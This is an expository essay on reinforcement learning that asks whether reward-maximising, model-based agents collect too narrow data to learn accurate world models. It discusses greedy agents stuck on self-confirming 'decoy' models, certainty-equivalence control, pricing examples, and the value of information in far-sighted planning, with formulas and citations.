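# Does reward maximisation deprive a model-based agent of the data it needs to learn a world model?

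## Reward, prediction and the data an agent collects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller or a program that plays a video game, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in some situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state.

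A reward-maximising agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting matters for learning because any reward from knowledge comes later, and $\gamma$ determines how much that reward counts.

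Some agents learn a policy directly from the rewards they receive. A model-based agent also learns a world model, a predictor $\hat P(s' \mid s, a)$ of the dynamics and often of the rewards too, and uses it to predict the outcomes of different courses of action. The data for this model usually come from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that acts only for reward may keep to a few high-reward situations and learn a model that is wrong everywhere else. It can act to improve its predictions instead, which gives it different data but means giving up some reward.

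### The loop

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the simplest way for a robot to learn a model and plan with it. The robot runs a starting policy and records every transition (state, action, reward, next state). It then fits a model by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual next states, summed over the recorded transitions, and plans with that model. They add that this works for fairly well-behaved systems, provided that the data have enough coverage of the possible states and actions.

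Most agents repeat these steps many times. The agent acts, stores each transition in a replay buffer, which holds its past experience, and refits the model to the buffer. It then either uses the model to compare imagined action sequences when it has to make a decision and carries out the start of the best one, or trains its policy on experience generated by the model. It acts again with the new plan or policy and adds the resulting transitions to the buffer.

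Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, trains a policy on both real and simulated experience. Dreamer, a more recent family of agents, trains its policy on trajectories simulated by a learned model that works on a compressed form of the agent's observations.

Imagined transitions cannot make up for missing data, because the model itself generates them. They can improve the policy but carry no new information about the dynamics. Murphy explains that it makes sense to start imagined trajectories from states the agent has actually visited, where the model is likely to be reliable. Errors compound as the trajectory continues.

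### Why unvisited situations carry no weight

The probability of a whole trajectory is a product. One factor is the probability of the starting state; then, for every step, there is a factor $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the action and a factor $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for what the environment does in response. The agent controls only the policy factors. Averaging over the steps of such trajectories gives the policy's visitation distribution, which records how often the policy brings the agent to each pair of state and action:

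$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(s_t = s,\; a_t = a)$$

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the model's training loss as an average over this distribution. With finitely many states and actions it is a weighted sum:

$$\ell(\hat P, \mu^\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)$$

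The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted distribution of next states is from the true one, and is zero when they agree. In continuous control it usually reduces to a squared error. Suppose a robot spends 99% of its steps in a corridor, 1% in a doorway and none in the cellar, and that its model's error is 0.01 in the corridor and 0.5 in the doorway. The loss is $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.0149$. The cellar adds nothing to the loss, however bad the model's predictions about it are. Those predictions may be right, but they depend on how the model extrapolates, because training has no data from the cellar to correct them.

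With a replay buffer, the weights come from a mixture of all the policies whose data are still in the buffer. An agent that started out acting almost at random keeps some of that early variety in its data. Murphy notes that a model trained on such a mixture, including data from very poor early policies, is valid over a wider region than one trained only on data from the current policy.

A low average loss is a much weaker property than accuracy everywhere. If the model's error is at most $\epsilon$ at every state-action pair, its estimate of any policy's return is off by at most the order of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, a result that Rajeswaran and colleagues call the simulation lemma. A low average error over visited pairs gives no such bound for policies that visit other pairs. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives an early guarantee with the same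 limit. If a good model of the exploration data exists, the agent does nearly as well as any policy whose visits resemble those data, but it may do much worse than a policy that behaves differently.

### Fitting the model and choosing the actions

"Objective" is ambiguous here because a model-based agent has one objective for fitting its model and another for choosing its actions. The data it collects are a consequence of its actions, not an objective. Jaeger and Geiger (2023) observe in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most methods treat optimising reward and collecting data jointly, and recommend looking at them separately.

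Most model-based algorithms train the model to predict accurately and then use it to find rewarding actions, according to Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In Dreamer, for example, the policy maximises reward, but the world model's loss penalises errors in predicting what the agent observes.

A few model-based agents are exceptions, because reward shapes how their models are trained. MuZero, a planning agent best known for board games, trains its model to predict rewards, values and policies, but not the full observation. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and policy together to maximise a single lower bound on expected return.

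Most of the literature on "objective mismatch" is about this fitting objective. A model with limited capacity may use it on background pixels and neglect the small moving object that matters for control. The forum post *More accurate models can be worse* makes the more general point that a model with more information in total may have less about the things one cares about. However, a better fitting objective does not by itself add new transitions to the buffer.

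The dispute over reward and data concerns the objective used to choose actions. Plan2Explore learns the same kind of latent world model as Dreamer but chooses actions with a different objective. According to *Learning to See through Action* (2026), it trains its policy inside the model to seek out places where an ensemble of predictors disagrees, a sign that the model is uncertain there. *Curiosity-Critic* (April 2026) also keeps prediction as the model's task, and proposes rewarding transitions that lower the model's error over everything the agent has visited so far.

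Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* formally separates how an agent learns from what it seeks. It defines several idealised agents that all learn in the same way, by weighing every computable environment consistent with their history, and that all choose the action with the highest expected future utility. They differ only in what counts as utility and in how they weight the future, so only some of them act for the sake of prediction. The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is its reward. The prediction-seeking agent's utility is 1 whenever it predicts its next input correctly, and the knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as observations rule out more candidate environments.

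### The argument in four premises

The case that reward-seeking leaves the model short of data runs as follows, with the obvious doubt beside each premise.

1. The policy decides the data. But an agent can also learn from data that somebody else collected, and the environment may carry it into new states whatever it does.
2. A reward-seeking policy visits little of what there is to visit. But the reward may lie in many places, and an agent that looks far enough ahead may explore for the sake of reward.
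3. A model fitted to narrow data is wrong elsewhere. But regularities that hold on the agent's path may hold off it too, and a good learner may pick them up.
4. Those errors matter. But a mistake about a situation that the agent never enters, and has no reason to enter, may cost it nothing.

The policy strongly influences the training data of an agent that learns only from its own experience, but has less influence when the data come from other sources. DreamerV4, the latest Dreamer that Murphy covers, fits its world model to 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, with their key presses and mouse movements but without rewards. Its policy then trains entirely in imagination, so the world model's data depended on how people played before the agent began to pursue reward. Changes in the environment also matter. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that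 appearances or physical properties can change after data collection, so that an agent leaves the region its data cover without choosing any unusual action.

The premise closest to common sense is that reward-seeking narrows the data an agent collects. Murphy describes the standard tension between trying new actions in new states, which helps in the long run, and staying in familiar territory, which secures reward now. As described, this is a tension between short-run and long-run reward, not between reward and knowledge.

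*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) provides direct experimental evidence of how coverage affects the model. It trained the same dynamics model on two datasets for each of two robot tasks. Each dataset combined the same 200 expert demonstrations with 1,000 episodes generated by a policy, including failures. One dataset used an early training checkpoint with broad coverage, and the other used the final, narrower checkpoint. On held-out episodes, the model trained on the broader data had lower error at every prediction horizon on both tasks. The held-out episodes came from the whole series of checkpoints, so they probably included many situations that the final policy seldom reaches. The experiment also compared broad with narrow policies, which is not quite the same as comparing curiosity with reward.

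Narrow data can sometimes be enough to learn the effects of actions if there is a lot of it. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) fitted a world model to 150 expert trajectories in a small maze called Four Rooms. The model was nearly useless for planning because it predicted the expert's move whatever action it was given. When the same model was fitted to 300,000 trajectories from the same source, its predictions responded almost perfectly to the action. One possible reason is that a deviation that occurs once in a thousand trajectories will most likely be absent from 150 of them but will appear about 300 times in 300,000. More data can make up for the small weight of such rare deviations in the loss, but it can't help with deviations the expert never makes, because their weight stays at zero.

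Whether the remaining errors matter depends on what the model is for. Rajeswaran and colleagues argue that a model for driving a car on the road need not be accurate about the many ways the car could tumble and crash, and that learning these may be unsafe. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) treats overfitting to the agent's own path as acceptable when there is a single task, but not when the environment changes.

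Even for a single task there is a catch, and Rajeswaran and colleagues give it a precise form. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy and $J$ the expected return in the real environment. Then the agent's shortfall satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; O\!\left(\epsilon_\pi + \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_M}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\mu^{\pi^*}_{P},\, \mu^{\pi^*}_{\hat P}\big)\right)$$

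$\epsilon_\pi$ is how far the agent's planning falls short of the best plan in its own model, and $\epsilon_M$ is the model's loss on the data that the agent's policy produces. More computation and data can shrink both. The last term compares where the best policy would actually go with where the model predicts it would go ($D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap). This term can stay large even if the agent perfectly predicts everything it sees. Because the bound is an upper limit, a large last term allows a loss of reward but does not guarantee one. The term still identifies which errors outside the agent's own data can reduce its reward, namely those that keep it from finding a better policy.

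### Two actions and a side room

A toy case can include both harmful and harmless errors. At every step, an agent can take a safe action, which it knows gives a reward of 0.5, or an action it has never tried. The agent assigns probability 0.3 to the untried action always giving a reward of 1, and 0.7 to it always giving 0, so a single try settles the matter. The agent can also walk into a side room. It knows that the room never gives any reward, but not how the things inside behave.

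Suppose the buffer contains only the safe action. A model then has zero loss whether it predicts a reward of 1 or 0 for the untried action, and whatever it predicts about the room. But if the untried action really gives a reward of 1, an agent that never finds out gets half a unit less reward than it could at every step, whereas a mistake about the contents of the room doesn't reduce its reward.

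Under the agent's current beliefs, one try of the unknown action has an expected reward of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. A greedy agent always takes the action that looks best under its current model and gives no weight to learning, so it never tries the unknown action. A sufficiently far-sighted agent does try it, because doing so might lead to more reward later, but neither agent has any reason to enter the room.

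## Greedy agents and the model errors they never correct

The greedy agent in the two-action case never tries the unknown action, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. More experience does not change this comparison, since a million steps only add a million copies of the same transition to the buffer.

If the prior probability is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the untried action looks better than the safe one, so the same agent tries it immediately and learns its reward. If the reward is 0, the agent returns to the safe action, having lost half a unit once. The agent gives learning no more weight than before and tries the action only because its initial estimate is high enough.

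### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

When a model overestimates the reward for an action, a greedy agent takes the action, receives less reward than predicted, and lowers the estimate when it refits the model. Dreamer agents can correct optimistic errors this way too. Trying the action can do harm, though. A robot whose model overrates a path along a cliff edge may fall and be destroyed on its first attempt. When a model underestimates an action enough that another looks better, the agent avoids it and never collects the data that would raise the estimate.

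Chance alone can produce the pessimistic error, as in a classic example repeated in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025). Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.9, another pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent starts by playing each once. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays. The better machine then has an average of 0, while the worse one's average will always stay above 0 because it has paid at least once. The agent therefore never plays the better machine again, and earns 0.4 less per play on average than it would there. If both machines pay on the first play and the agent continues with the worse one, that machine's average drops below 1 the first time it pays nothing, and the agent switches.

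Some algorithms exploit this asymmetry. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018) describes the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the agent acts as if a favourable version of the unknown dynamics were the true one. In the two-action case, such an agent would treat the untried action as worth 1 and take it. However, finding a suitably optimistic model can be computationally intractable.

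People also make the pessimistic error, and psychologists call the result a learning trap. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) showed participants sixteen toy blocks one at a time, in four types (black or white, spotted or striped). Placing a block on a machine won one star or sticker if the block was a "zaff" and lost two if it was not. Putting the block away left the score unchanged and did not show whether it was a zaff. Three of the four types were zaffs. Of the 42 adults in the first study, 69% ended with a rule based on colour alone or pattern alone, which wrongly excluded one type of zaff, and 10% found the true rule. A later study compared 64 children aged four to seven with 45 adults. The age groups made similar guesses about untried blocks, but when they expected a block to lose, the four- and five-year-olds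 still tried it with an estimated probability of 76%, against 6% for adults. These children were much more likely to learn the rule, yet they finished with fewer rewards (8.75 against 11.16). In the last study the experimenters chose the evidence. When participants saw all four types, 59% of the young children and 43% of the adults found the rule; when they saw only three, 16% and 6% did. The difference in learning therefore came mostly from the data, although the adults' caution was not obviously a mistake in such a short game. A player who considers only the current block should try it if the chance of a zaff exceeds two thirds. When a type first appears, with three more such blocks to come, a player who plans ahead should try it if the chance exceeds one third.

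### Decoys

The slot machines are a hard case for a greedy agent because playing one gives it no information about the other. Actions are usually more closely related. If the agent knows that the two machines' average payouts add up to 1.4, it learns about both by playing either one, and greedy choice works. Its success therefore depends on how much the data from an inferior action reveal about the alternatives, and Slivkins and colleagues turn this into an exact condition.

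The analysis begins with bandit problems, in which the agent chooses from the same set of actions, called arms, in every round. Let $f^*(a)$ be the true average reward of arm $a$, and let $\mathcal F$ be a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes $f^*$. The greedy algorithm starts with some data that it did not choose. In each round it picks the function in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest squared error on all the data so far, then takes the arm with the highest reward under that function.

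An inferior arm is self-identifiable if knowing its average reward is enough to show that it is inferior. Formally, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ with $f(a) = f^*(a)$ must rate some other arm above $a$. The whole problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior arms are. A decoy is a function $f_{\text{dec}}$ in $\mathcal F$ whose own best arm, $a_{\text{dec}}$, satisfies

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*),$$

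where $a^*$ is the truly best arm. An agent that believes the decoy takes $a_{\text{dec}}$, gets exactly the average reward it predicted, and has no reason to change its mind. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy, because an inferior arm that fails the test is the best arm of some function that is right about it.

Every decoy contains a pessimistic error about the best arm. Since $f_{\text{dec}}$ rates $a^*$ below $a_{\text{dec}}$,

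$$f_{\text{dec}}(a^*) < f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*).$$

In the two-action case, suppose the untried action really gives 1. The model that predicts 0 for it is a decoy, because that model's best action is the safe one, for which it correctly predicts 0.5. If the untried action really gives 0, there is no decoy, because trying it once shows that it is inferior.

The theorem concerns regret, the total reward lost by comparison with always taking the best arm. Let $K$ be the number of arms and $T_0$ the number of starting rounds. Let $\Gamma$ be the function-gap, the smallest amount by which any rival function differs from the true one on an arm where they disagree. If the problem is self-identifiable, then whatever the starting data, expected regret after $t$ rounds is at most

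$$T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma}\right)^2 \cdot O(\log t).$$

If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, then with some probability $p > 0$ it chooses the decoy in every later round. Its expected regret is therefore at least $(t - T_0)\, p\, \big(f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\big)$, which grows linearly with $t$.

Slivkins and colleagues prove the first half by supposing that the agent has taken some inferior arm $a$ very often. The arm's observed average reward is then very close to its true mean. A function with the wrong value for $a$ misses that average by at least about $\Gamma/2$, and the penalty grows with every further sample. The true function's error, measured against the arms' observed averages, stays small. Least squares must therefore select a function with the right value for $a$. By self-identifiability, any such function assigns a higher value to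 another arm, so the agent cannot choose $a$ again.

The proof of the second half combines two events, each of which has positive probability. First, noise puts the single starting sample of each other arm near the value that the decoy predicts for it. Second, the running average of the decoy arm stays near its true value for ever. The decoy predicts that true value correctly, so when both events happen, it fits the data best in every round. The agent therefore keeps taking the decoy arm and never collects the samples of the other arms that could offset the misleading ones.

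A positive probability can still be tiny. The proven lower bound on $p$ is of the form $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2)}$, where $\Gamma$ is now the decoy's gap, and with two arms and a gap of 0.1 the ratio $K/\Gamma^2$ is 200. The real chance can be far higher, as the 5% in the slot-machine example shows. The theorem proves that the agent can get stuck for ever, but it gives much less information about how often this happens, or how much reward the agent loses when the decoy arm is nearly as good as the best one.

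The successes are also little evidence in favour of greedy choice, because it does well in self-identifiable problems only as a result of their being easy. Slivkins and colleagues prove that in such a problem, regret grows more slowly than time for any algorithm that stops taking an arm once the data have identified its value and shown it to be inferior.

The results for infinitely many candidate functions are similar but less complete. In this case, a greedy agent's fitted function can keep changing forever while the arm it recommends stays the same, so a changing model does not show that the agent is still exploring.

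### From arms to policies

In reinforcement learning the agent chooses a policy for a whole episode and observes a trajectory. Slivkins and colleagues cover this case by replacing the arm with a policy and the reward function with a model $M$, which gives for each policy $\pi$ a probability distribution $M(\pi)$ over rewards and observations. The observations can be complete trajectories. A model is a decoy if its best policy $\pi_{\text{dec}}$ is not the truly best policy, and

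$$M_{\text{dec}}(\pi_{\text{dec}}) = M^*(\pi_{\text{dec}})$$

as distributions, where $M^*$ is the true model. The decoy must be right about everything the agent would observe while following $\pi_{\text{dec}}$, and not just about the average return.

Suppose a robot's model wrongly predicts that the cellar is empty, when it contains a large reward, and the robot's plan never leads there. If the model predicts the corridor and doorway perfectly, no model can have a lower loss on the robot's own data, and the robot's plan is the best one for a house with an empty cellar. In the bound of Rajeswaran and colleagues, the terms for planning error and model loss are both zero, so the whole shortfall comes from the last term, the model's error about where the best policy would go. A mistake about the side room does not make a model a decoy, because the robot's policy is still the best one.

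The greedy algorithm for this setting selects the model under which the recorded outcomes are most likely, then follows that model's best policy. The result has the same form as before. Regret grows logarithmically if there is no decoy, but if there is one, some starting data give the agent a positive probability of following the decoy policy forever, even when those data include many samples of every policy. The proof compares the likelihoods of the true model and a false one. Each episode raises the true model's relative likelihood on average if the two models disagree about the policy in use, and leaves it unchanged if they agree.

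The theorem requires finite sets of policies, models and outcomes, with the true model among the candidates. It also assumes that the models' probabilities for any outcome differ by at most a fixed factor, so no single observation can rule a model out. The deterministic two-action case violates that assumption, although the definition of a decoy still applies. Learned neural networks don't neatly satisfy any of these conditions, so the theorem is best read as a precise account of how a greedy agent gets stuck, not as a prediction about a particular robot.

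### Which problems have decoys

Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all instances of several standard bandit problems. One is the linear bandit, where each arm is a list of features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose there are two features that can each be +1 or −1, with true weights 0.6 and 0.2. The best arm is (+1, +1), with a reward of 0.8. A model with weights 0.2 and −0.2 instead picks (+1, −1) and predicts a reward of 0.4, which is also that arm's true reward (0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4). The agent can take this arm forever without finding an error, while the model values the best arm at 0. Their general construction likewise reverses the sign of the weight on the feature that matters least and adjusts the other weights to match.

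Decoys are just as common when the agent knows only that similar arms have similar rewards (a Lipschitz bandit). Almost any inferior arm can then be the top of a false peak, because the agent can't rule out a function that falls away from that arm on all sides as steeply as the Lipschitz condition allows. For rewards that follow a quadratic curve, the decoy is the same curve shifted one grid step sideways and slightly down, so that its peak touches the true curve. Such a decoy can be almost harmless. If the grid steps are 0.1 and the reward falls off as the square of the distance from the peak, the agent loses only 0.01 per round, although its regret grows linearly and so counts as failure in the theorem.

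Greedy agents do better when the environment varies their situation. In a contextual bandit the agent sees a context before each choice, just as a news site has information about the visitor before it selects an article. Suppose again that rewards are a weighted sum of features, and that each arm's features vary independently from visitor to visitor in every direction. Then the features of the articles shown also span all directions, whatever policy the site follows, and the articles' average rewards determine every weight, so there is no decoy. Very small variations around a single context are enough. However, earlier regret guarantees have the form $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma$ is the size of the variation and $T$ the number of rounds, so they weaken as the variation shrinks.

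Varied contexts do not help a greedy agent if only one arm carries some feature. If the model's weight for that feature is wrongly low, the agent will avoid that arm for every visitor, and rewards from other arms will never correct the weight. Varied contexts also fail to help in the Lipschitz version, where decoys are still the usual case, because what the agent learns about one region does not determine the rewards in a distant one. A greedy agent seems to need both varied contexts and a model that lets it infer exactly the rewards of arms it has not taken from those of arms it has.

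Varied starting states could help a model-based agent the way varied contexts help a bandit agent. This help is less dependable, though, because the agent's actions influence which states it reaches after the first step.

### Two models that one controller cannot separate

A small control problem shows that data can fail to identify the dynamics without leaving the agent stuck. Let the state be a single number $x$, such as a deviation from a target temperature. The controller applies an input $u$, and the next state is

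$$x' = a x + b u + \text{noise}.$$

The agent knows neither $a$ nor $b$, and its controller always applies $u = -0.8x$. With $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.5$, the predicted next state is $1.0x - 0.4x = 0.6x$. The prediction is the same with $a = 1.4$ and $b = 1.0$, since $1.4x - 0.8x = 0.6x$, and with any other values that satisfy $a - 0.8b = 0.6$. More data only make the agent more certain that $a - 0.8b = 0.6$. The noise does not help either, because $u$ is still $-0.8x$ however much $x$ varies.

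The models disagree when the controller changes. With $u = -1.2x$, the first model predicts a next state of $0.4x$ and the second predicts $0.2x$. With the input switched off, the first predicts that a deviation will persist unchanged, and the second predicts that it will grow by 40% per step. In general, as Faradonbeh and colleagues explain, an agent using a fixed linear controller $u = Lx$ can learn at best the combined matrix $A + BL$, not the state matrix $A$ and the input matrix $B$ separately.

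Whether this traps a greedy agent depends on its objective. The greedy approach, which control theorists call certainty equivalence, is to estimate the dynamics and then apply the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact. Write the controller as $u = -kx$, and let the cost per step be $x^2 + \rho u^2$, where $\rho$ is the weight on the input. The best long-run $k$ under each model is as follows.

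| Input penalty $\rho$ | Best $k$ if $a=1.0$, $b=0.5$ | Best $k$ if $a=1.4$, $b=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4.69 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Suppose that the truth is $a = 1.0$, $b = 0.5$, and that the agent has data only from $k = 0.8$ and has settled on the wrong model. With no penalty on the input, the best choice under that model is $k = 1.4$. The agent switches and expects the next state to be 0 on average, but observes an average of $0.3x$. This discrepancy gives it the information it lacked. With an input penalty of $\rho = 0.94$, the best choice under the wrong model is $k = 1.0$, and the change of controller again exposes the error. In both cases the agent could not identify the dynamics from its old data, but acting on the wrong model led it to collect new data that revealed the mistake.

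When $\rho = 4.69$, the best controller under the wrong model has $k = 0.8$, which the agent already uses. The wrong model is a decoy here, because the controller that is actually best is much gentler, with $k = 0.41$. The agent's long-run cost is about 29% higher than necessary. The wrong model is again too pessimistic about the alternative. It predicts that the gentler controller would leave 99% of a deviation in place at each step, when it would actually leave 79%.

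This trap is easy to escape, because a few observations under a different controller, or a little random variation added to $u$, would distinguish the models. Faradonbeh and colleagues prove that certainty equivalence with suitable randomisation has regret that grows only a little faster than the square root of time.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need the missing information. With no penalty on the input, the models $(1.0, 0.5)$ and $(2.0, 1.0)$ both have $k = 2$ as their best controller, and under it both predict an average next state of 0. An agent that uses $k = 2$ will never find out which model is true, but it loses no reward as a result. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, turns this into a general criterion, which holds if every small change to the dynamics that would be invisible under the optimal controller also leaves the optimal controller unchanged.

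Liu's theorem assumes a positive penalty on the input and compares models close to a known one, within a distance that shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows. If the criterion holds, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as $\log T$, or stays bounded if none of the possible changes to the dynamics affects the optimal controller to first order. If the criterion fails, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt T$. These limits apply to every learning method, including ones that explore deliberately. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) gives a related lower bound that increases with the number of parameter directions that the optimal policy leaves untested.

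When the state matrix is invertible, as it is for a single state with $a \neq 0$, Liu shows that the criterion holds only if the optimal controller's data identify the whole model, apart from redundant parameters. The table's cases with a positive penalty therefore fail the criterion when both coefficients are unknown. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) covers zero and partly zero penalties. It proves that certainty equivalence with a short initial exploration phase has expected regret of order $\log^2 T$ whenever the data collected under optimal control identify the optimal controller, even if they leave other parts of the dynamics unknown.

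### Prices that confirm a wrong demand curve

Decoys are particularly easy to find in pricing. Suppose a shop sells on average $10 - p$ units at price $p$. Revenue then peaks at 25, at a price of 5. The shop wrongly believes that it sells $12 - 1.5p$ units, which makes 4 the best price and gives predicted sales of 6. Actual sales at that price also average 6, so the shop sees its belief confirmed and earns 24. If it instead believes that it sells $14 - \tfrac{7}{3}p$ units, it sets a price of 3, correctly predicts sales of 7, and earns only 21. Every price below 10 has a self-confirming demand curve of this kind.

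den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, contrast this with the problem of hitting a known target. If the shop wants to sell exactly 6 units, the belief $12 - 1.5p$ recommends a price of 4, and so does the truth. Any wrong belief that its own data confirm still leads to the right price, because the data confirm the belief precisely when the shop is hitting its target. In revenue maximisation the right sales level is itself unknown, and each wrong self-confirming belief leads to a wrong price. The two problems have almost the same mathematics, and the same kind of error is harmless in one and costly in the other.

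Den Boer and Zwart prove that a greedy seller can end up with such a belief even when sales are noisy and the seller has data from more than one price, as is usually the case in a real shop. Their seller tries two different prices, then repeatedly fits a line to all past sales and charges the price that would be best if that line were correct. With normally distributed demand, there is a positive probability that the price never converges to the best one. In the proof, early noise pushes the price to the highest permitted value and keeps it there. They admit that this failure is of limited interest, since a manager who saw the price stuck at the ceiling would raise the ceiling. However, their simulations suggest that prices can also settle at a wrong value inside the permitted range.

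*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) shows that the problem does not depend on ceilings. The paper calls it incomplete learning, a term that economists first used for far-sighted agents, which can also stop learning. In the paper's main example, the agent chooses a number $x$ and observes $\theta x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The unknown $\theta$ is 2.5. The agent starts with $x = 1$, and after each observation it re-estimates $\theta$ by least squares and sets $x$ to the estimate minus 1. If the estimate drifts towards 1, $x$ drifts towards 0, where the observation is pure noise. As $x$ gets closer to 0, new observations correct the estimate less, so $x$ tends to stay there. In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods, the estimate settled at 1 in 20% of runs and near 2.5 in the rest, and the split was unchanged after 30,000 periods.

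Keskin and Zeevi assume this control rule rather than derive it from a reward, but the same thing can happen to a profit-maximising seller. In one of their pricing models, average demand is proportional to $p^{-\theta}$, where $p$ is the price and $\theta$ measures how sensitive buyers are to it. At a price of 1, average demand is the same whatever $\theta$ is. If each unit costs 0.5 to make and the seller believes $\theta = 2$, the seller will calculate that 1 is the most profitable price, and can never learn from sales at that price that the belief is wrong. If $\theta$ is really 3, the most profitable price is 0.75.

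An agent can stay stuck even when its environment changes. Keskin and Zeevi repeated their simulation with $\theta$ rising and falling in a regular cycle between 2.5 and 4.5, and about 20% of runs again settled at 1. An agent that has stopped testing its environment cannot detect changes in it. Learning resumes reliably only if $\theta$ moves away from the uninformative value fast enough. Keskin and Zeevi also prove that an agent can avoid getting stuck, without any deliberate exploration, by basing its estimates only on a suitably chosen window of recent data. This is probably because estimates from less data are noisier, and the noise keeps changing the controls.

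den Boer and Zwart's remedy is more direct. Their seller charges the price that currently looks best unless it falls too close to the average of all past prices, in which case the seller must pick a price outside a "taboo interval" around that average. The interval shrinks over time, slowly enough for the estimates to converge to the truth and fast enough for the price to converge to the best one. Total lost revenue then grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$, which is close to the best rate that any method can achieve in several versions of the problem.

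## Far-sighted agents and the value of information

The seller with a taboo interval experiments because a rule forces it to. A seller that maximises long-run revenue should not need the rule, because knowing the demand curve raises later revenue and the seller can count that gain when it sets today's price. This is the main objection to the premise that a reward-seeking policy visits little of its environment.

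In the two-action case, where the safe action gives 0.5 and the untried one has a 30% chance of always giving 1, it is easy to work out when the gain is large enough. Suppose the agent has $N$ steps left. If it tries the unknown action once and then keeps to whichever action is better, it expects 0.3 on the first step and $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ on each later one, which makes

$$0.3 + 0.65(N-1) = 0.65N - 0.35.$$

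Taking only the safe action gives a total reward of $0.5N$ over $N$ steps. The trial has a higher expected total once $N$ reaches 3, where it gives 1.6 compared with 1.5 for the safe action. With an infinite horizon and discount factor $\gamma$, the trial is better when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.57.

The gain of 0.15 per step is the value of information. It is the difference between choosing after the agent has learned which model $M$ is true and choosing now:

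$$\mathbb{E}_M\Big[\max_a r_M(a)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_M\big[r_M(a)\big].$$

The value of information can't be negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. It is zero when the same action is best whatever the agent learns. The best action doesn't depend on what the side room contains, so even a very patient agent won't give up 0.5 of reward per step to study it.

The agent would enter the room if it contained something useful. Suppose the untried action either gives a reward or destroys the agent, and a note in the room reveals which. Trying the action without reading the note now has an expected total reward of $0.3N$, compared with $0.5N$ for the safe action, so it is worse at every horizon. Spending one step reading the note and then acting on it has an expected total reward of $0.65(N-1)$, which is better than the safe action when $N$ is at least 5.

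Patience also determines how unlikely a reward can be and still be worth checking. If the untried action pays with probability $p$, and failure is harmless again, a trial is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma},$$

which is about 1% for $\gamma = 0.99$. Below that, a far-sighted agent leaves the action alone for good, just as a greedy one does, but it has weighed what a trial might teach it and found the price too high.

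### Planning over beliefs

Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, developed this idea in 1960–61 under the name dual control: an input steers the system and at the same time produces data about it. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Bayesian reinforcement learning is the same idea under another name. The main step is to treat the unknown parameters of the dynamics as part of the state. The agent cannot see them, so it keeps a belief $w$, a probability for each possible model, and plans for how its actions will change both the physical state and the belief:

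$$V(s, w) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma V(s', w') \;\big|\; s, w, a \,\big]$$

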